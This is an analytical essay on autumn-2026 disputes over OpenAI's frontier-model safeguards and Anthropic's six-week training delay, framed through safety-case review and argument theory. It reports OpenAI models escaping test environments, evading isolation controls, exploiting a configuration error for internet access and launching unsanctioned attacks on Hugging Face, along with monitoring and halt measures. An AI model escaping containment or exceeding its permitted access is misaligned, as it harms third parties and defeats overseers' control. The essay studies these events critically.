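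Current British practice keeps the roles further apart. The organisation that operates an aircraft owns its safety case, and the Military Aviation Authority looks for evidence that someone independent has examined it. The operator may choose the reviewer, as long as commercial interests, colleagues or senior officers do not put undue pressure on that person. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee* also sets up a forum for everyone with safety responsibilities. The forum's tasks include promoting the recognition of dissenting views and challenges to the safety argument.

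A committee can still fall into the Nimrod pattern if its members assume that someone else has done the reading. One precaution is to have reviewers record how they checked each claim as well as sign the review. In the dispute over M, R could ask E which of D's claims it tested, which it checked only on paper and which it took on trust. If E replied that it tested M on novices but took D's word that the released version would have the same safeguards, R could not count the claim about safeguards as independently checked, and K would know to ask about it first.

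## Disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety claims in autumn 2026

In December 2026 a real evaluator published the kind of record that R might want from E. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported how well two OpenAI models could carry out cyberattacks. It stated that it had tested them with their safeguards switched off, so readers could tell that the results were evidence about the models' abilities and not the safeguards. OpenAI had described its safeguards about two weeks earlier. By then a state government, several nonprofits and three of its own former researchers were disputing different parts of its case. Meanwhile, its rival Anthropic was defending a claim that it was slowing down for safety. Aakhus and Lewiński's questions about players, positions and places apply to both disputes.

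### What OpenAI has to defend

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's most capable ("frontier") models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the document describes safeguards at three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, models have no live internet access and monitors track everything they do. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

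In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concedes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, because monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

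EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its test environments were impossible to breach, which it could hardly have done after these incidents. Its position is closer to D's, that the safeguards together make it reasonable to keep training and releasing such models. OpenAI would have to defend this position even if it had published nothing, because it is still training and releasing them. Most of its critics had spoken before 18 November, so they were disputing the position rather than the document's wording.

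### A rating that the evaluator supports

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' abilities are. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might meet this threshold.

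AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports the Critical rating for both models. Each model compromised a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model never did. But the network had no active defenders, so it may not count as a hardened target in OpenAI's sense. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a second evaluator, Irregular, also reports a sharp rise in ability over the earlier model, although neither model solved any task in one test's hardest category. These limits leave some room to argue that the rating is too high, but none of OpenAI's main critics has done so.

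AISI and OpenAI agree on the rating, whereas in the two-party model the evaluator doubts what the developer defends. Their agreement makes it harder for OpenAI to defend its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. Because AISI confirmed the rating, every critic of the safeguards can now cite an independent source for the premise that OpenAI needs very good ones.

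AISI is also a critic on the question of what OpenAI's models do when nobody has asked them to attack. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through its suppliers) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding is closer to what went wrong in July than a test of the model's abilities is. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own cyber tests, so OpenAI is not the only organisation that has had trouble controlling such agents.

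Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that another British body, the National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the December result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience. That advice would be sensible even if OpenAI's safeguards were excellent, since attackers may get similar abilities from another developer's model. An analyst who lists the centre among OpenAI's critics is therefore attributing to it a view that its advice does not depend on.

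### The safeguards in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring they needed. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. The legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*.

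Part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. If so, the two sides can accept the same figure and still disagree about what it proves. The count is evidence of poor containment, but it is also partly evidence of good monitoring, because a company that monitors its models closely will record more incidents than one that doesn't. The state complains about both OpenAI's containment and its monitoring.

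OpenAI has responded that it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency, according to the summary in AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026). Mills reports that on the day of the lawsuit OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. These replies bear on California's request for a court order requiring safeguards, because a court has less reason to issue one if OpenAI already has them. But the state also wants financial penalties, and whether OpenAI deserves those depends on what it did last summer. New safeguards don't show whether the old ones were adequate, since a company may improve safeguards that were inadequate or ones that were already good enough.

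The thirty-five seconds are counted from when someone gives the order to halt. California says the July attack lasted more than two days, and a quick halt doesn't help until someone knows there is something to halt. The automatic alert and pause address the July incident much better, provided the monitors notice the escape. OpenAI says it tests its barriers by having teams of its own models try to get out. This is a reasonable test, but unless the monitors are already reliable, it might be hard to tell a model that found a way out from one that didn't.

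California can also hold OpenAI to statements the company has made elsewhere. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Anyone may now ask whether OpenAI had such documentation for each of its runs since then. They can't use this passage to demand a full safety case for every run, because OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, as the Nimrod showed, a safety case doesn't protect people if nobody reads it.

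In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's transparency law for frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. An official who reads it will mainly want to know whether OpenAI does what the law requires. OpenAI could win that argument and still lose the one about whether its safeguards are good enough, since it says some of its internal practices go beyond the legal minimum.

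### Who may talk to the evaluator

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

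Some of these statements are compatible. Talking to METR may have been part of Korbak's job, and he may still have violated a fair policy by what he told METR or how he told it. Judging this requires knowing the policy's terms, what the researchers passed on, and whether OpenAI enforced the same policy against people who shared information for other purposes. Public statements are a poor way to settle this, because OpenAI can't publish the sensitive information to prove that it was sensitive.

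None of the three researchers needs to show that OpenAI's safeguards are weak or its ratings wrong. But the outcome affects how much everyone else can rely on an evaluator's findings. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them which tests went badly and what the official account leaves out, much as a reviewer of the Nimrod safety case would have depended on the maintainers at Kinloss. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, it is less reassuring than before when an outside evaluator finds nothing wrong at OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that it can give evaluators deep access only if it can trust its staff to respect the limits. That is a fair point about secrecy in general, but it doesn't settle whether these limits were reasonable.

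OpenAI employees can internally flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure. Disagreements about disclosure go to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as made up of its own leaders. The group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership may reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This arrangement suits an engineer who disagrees with her manager about whether an incident was serious, but it would be less useful to someone who thought the leadership was hiding one. Staff also have to know who is responsible for what, and that changed over the summer. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

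The White House wants a more formal outside check. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so an auditor may have no common standard to apply for up to a month. It could usefully check whether OpenAI follows its own rules, but it would have to decide for itself whether those rules were good enough. The administration has not had to judge the rules either, because it asks only for an outside check, which OpenAI has accepted.

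### Whether anyone should build such models

Nonprofits including Public Citizen made the most sweeping objection. On 12 November they sued five developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Like Bonta, they rely on California's law against unfair business practices. But they want OpenAI to stop developing these models, while Bonta wants it to develop them with better safeguards, so a ruling that granted everything Bonta asked for would have given the nonprofits very little.

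The nonprofits cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity. Using an opponent's commitments this way is effective, but the argument has a gap. Someone who warns of a danger may want development to stop or may want it done more safely, and most of the companies' warnings are of the second kind. To justify a halt from these warnings, the nonprofits need the further premise that the developers cannot or will not make the models safe. The July attack and the incidents in Bonta's complaint are evidence for that premise, though they fall well short of proving it.

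The table sets out where each party stands. A dash means that the party's stated case does not depend on the question.

| Party | Are the models' cyber abilities Critical? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Can outsiders check enough? | May OpenAI go on building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes, and it is adding evaluators | Yes |
| AISI | Yes | Not tested in December | – | – |
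| California | – | Not last summer | No, OpenAI obstructed its investigations | Yes, with better safeguards |
| Dismissed researchers | – | – | They fear that staff will hold back | – |
| White House | – | – | Companies should hire auditors | – |
| Nonprofits | – | – | – | No |

For some purposes, it is right to read these disputes as OpenAI against its critics. OpenAI made the models and has most of the evidence, so it has the burden of proof in the second and third columns, whoever is asking. Anyone who wants to know how well it has defended its safeguards can collect the objections to them in one list and ignore who raised each. Bonta's lawsuit fits the two-party model even more closely, with a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge who will decide whether particular claims succeed.

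The same reading groups AISI with the nonprofits, although in December AISI agreed with OpenAI on the only question it had tested. The reading also obscures how OpenAI's arguments in one place could damage it in another. If its lawyers tell one San Francisco court that last summer's incidents were excusable because no one yet knew how to contain such capable models, the nonprofits could quote that in the other case as a reason to stop building them. If the lawyers instead tell the second court that OpenAI has these models firmly under control, Bonta can ask why it lost control of them 80 times. OpenAI could consistently argue that containment was hard in July and is good enough now, but that defence has to fit both cases. An analyst who studies only one of the lawsuits will not see why OpenAI chose its words so carefully.

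### Anthropic's six weeks

The second dispute is about pace. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had taken such a step by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as explaining that the time was mainly for improving the model's alignment (how far it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few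 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. It estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks.

Both assessments could be right, because Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. For a company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half the lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic a lot. But the world gains much less time than Anthropic gives up, because other companies keep working in the meantime and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues.

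How far the estimate counts against Anthropic depends on what the delay was for. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the delay may be worthwhile even if it postpones nothing, and the forecast does not measure that benefit. But Amodei announced the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier", and it is a very weak example of slowing the whole field. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, says in Anthropic's defence that the company is making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. Those steps might slow Anthropic more than the delay does, but the estimate of two to three days covers only the delay.

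### One verdict and several reasons

On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the delay, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement says Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers range from safety researchers to accelerationists (people who want AI to advance faster), according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

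Safety researchers and accelerationists can both sign the statement because it accuses Anthropic of an inconsistency, which the company could remove by either stopping racing or stopping its warnings. A safety researcher presumably wants it to stop racing, while an accelerationist may see nothing wrong with racing and object to the warnings. The published accounts do not give each signer's reasons, so this division is partly a guess. Amodei does describe objections to the warnings in his September essay, where he writes that informing the public about risks and calling for regulation get the company accused of hype, "doomerism" or trying to capture its regulators.

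The signers are an unusual collective antagonist because they have agreed on a text. This makes it easy to report their verdict and overlook their reasons. The number of signatures shows that many people accept the verdict, but not that 1,000 people accept any one argument for it. A two-party reading is still partly right, because "Anthropic is a safe AI company" is a claim that one can affirm or deny, and the signers deny it together. A newspaper can report the number without misleading anyone, but it would mislead readers if it added that 1,000 people want Anthropic to slow down.

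Amodei and the signers may not contradict each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) says that Anthropic's founders hoped to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with what it would be if the company did not exist. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe were 12 per cent without Anthropic and 10 per cent with it. Amodei could then say that Anthropic had made the world safer, and the signers could say, without contradicting him, that no company that helps to bring about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is safe. To refute Amodei, a critic would have to argue that the world would be no worse off without Anthropic, perhaps because its success pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

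Other critics doubt the company's reasoning or its right to decide. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. A longer delay would not answer this objection, because it is to a premise. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz could fairly ask him what evidence would change the company's mind. The organisers of the statement can ask this more pointedly, because Anthropic has already withdrawn one set of commitments to pause. A delay that has already happened is better evidence of good faith than a promise, since the company can't take it back.

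Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, had objected in September on other grounds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view the trouble with a voluntary delay is that it is voluntary. Amodei's best answer is that he also wants legislation. His November essay proposes five principles for it:

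- companies must assess the risks of their models
- companies must submit to testing and auditing
- evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a speed limit keeps AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- the law governs the pace of the frontier as a whole

Karpf could support all five and still distrust a set of rules whose first draft came from one of the companies it would bind.

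If Anthropic announced a delay of six months instead of six weeks, the longer delay would not satisfy all these critics, and some would like it less.

| Who | Objection or finding | Would six months answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The delay gains the world only days | Partly |
| Safety researchers who signed | Anthropic is racing (presumed) | Partly |
| Accelerationists who signed | Anthropic exaggerates the danger (presumed) | No, and they might object more |
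| Mowshowitz | Amodei has not argued that AI will go well | No |
| Karpf | The company should not be the one to decide | No |
| Nonprofits suing Anthropic | It should not build such models | No, unless the delay became permanent |

### The companies as each other's critics

OpenAI and Anthropic are co-defendants in the nonprofits' lawsuit, and critics often speak of "the labs" as if they were one party. The two companies have moved closer on the general question. Karpf reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. OpenAI has also said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

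On 30 November OpenAI made its own proposal. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before going past each one. They argue that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, so all should follow the same rules. The proposal does not specify where the limits would lie or what developers would have to show to pass them.

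One measure OpenAI suggests is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that may not improve its model's text prediction can still use rewards to train the model to carry out tasks better, and some of those tasks may be dangerous.

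This objection is useful, and few people outside such companies have the data to make it. An analyst who treats the two companies as one accused party would have no way to record it. The nonprofits and Karpf can also quote it, since a leading developer has now said publicly that a rival's proposed measure of safety would be easy to cheat. But they would not want the argument to stay between the companies, because so far only companies that would have to obey the limit are discussing how to measure it.
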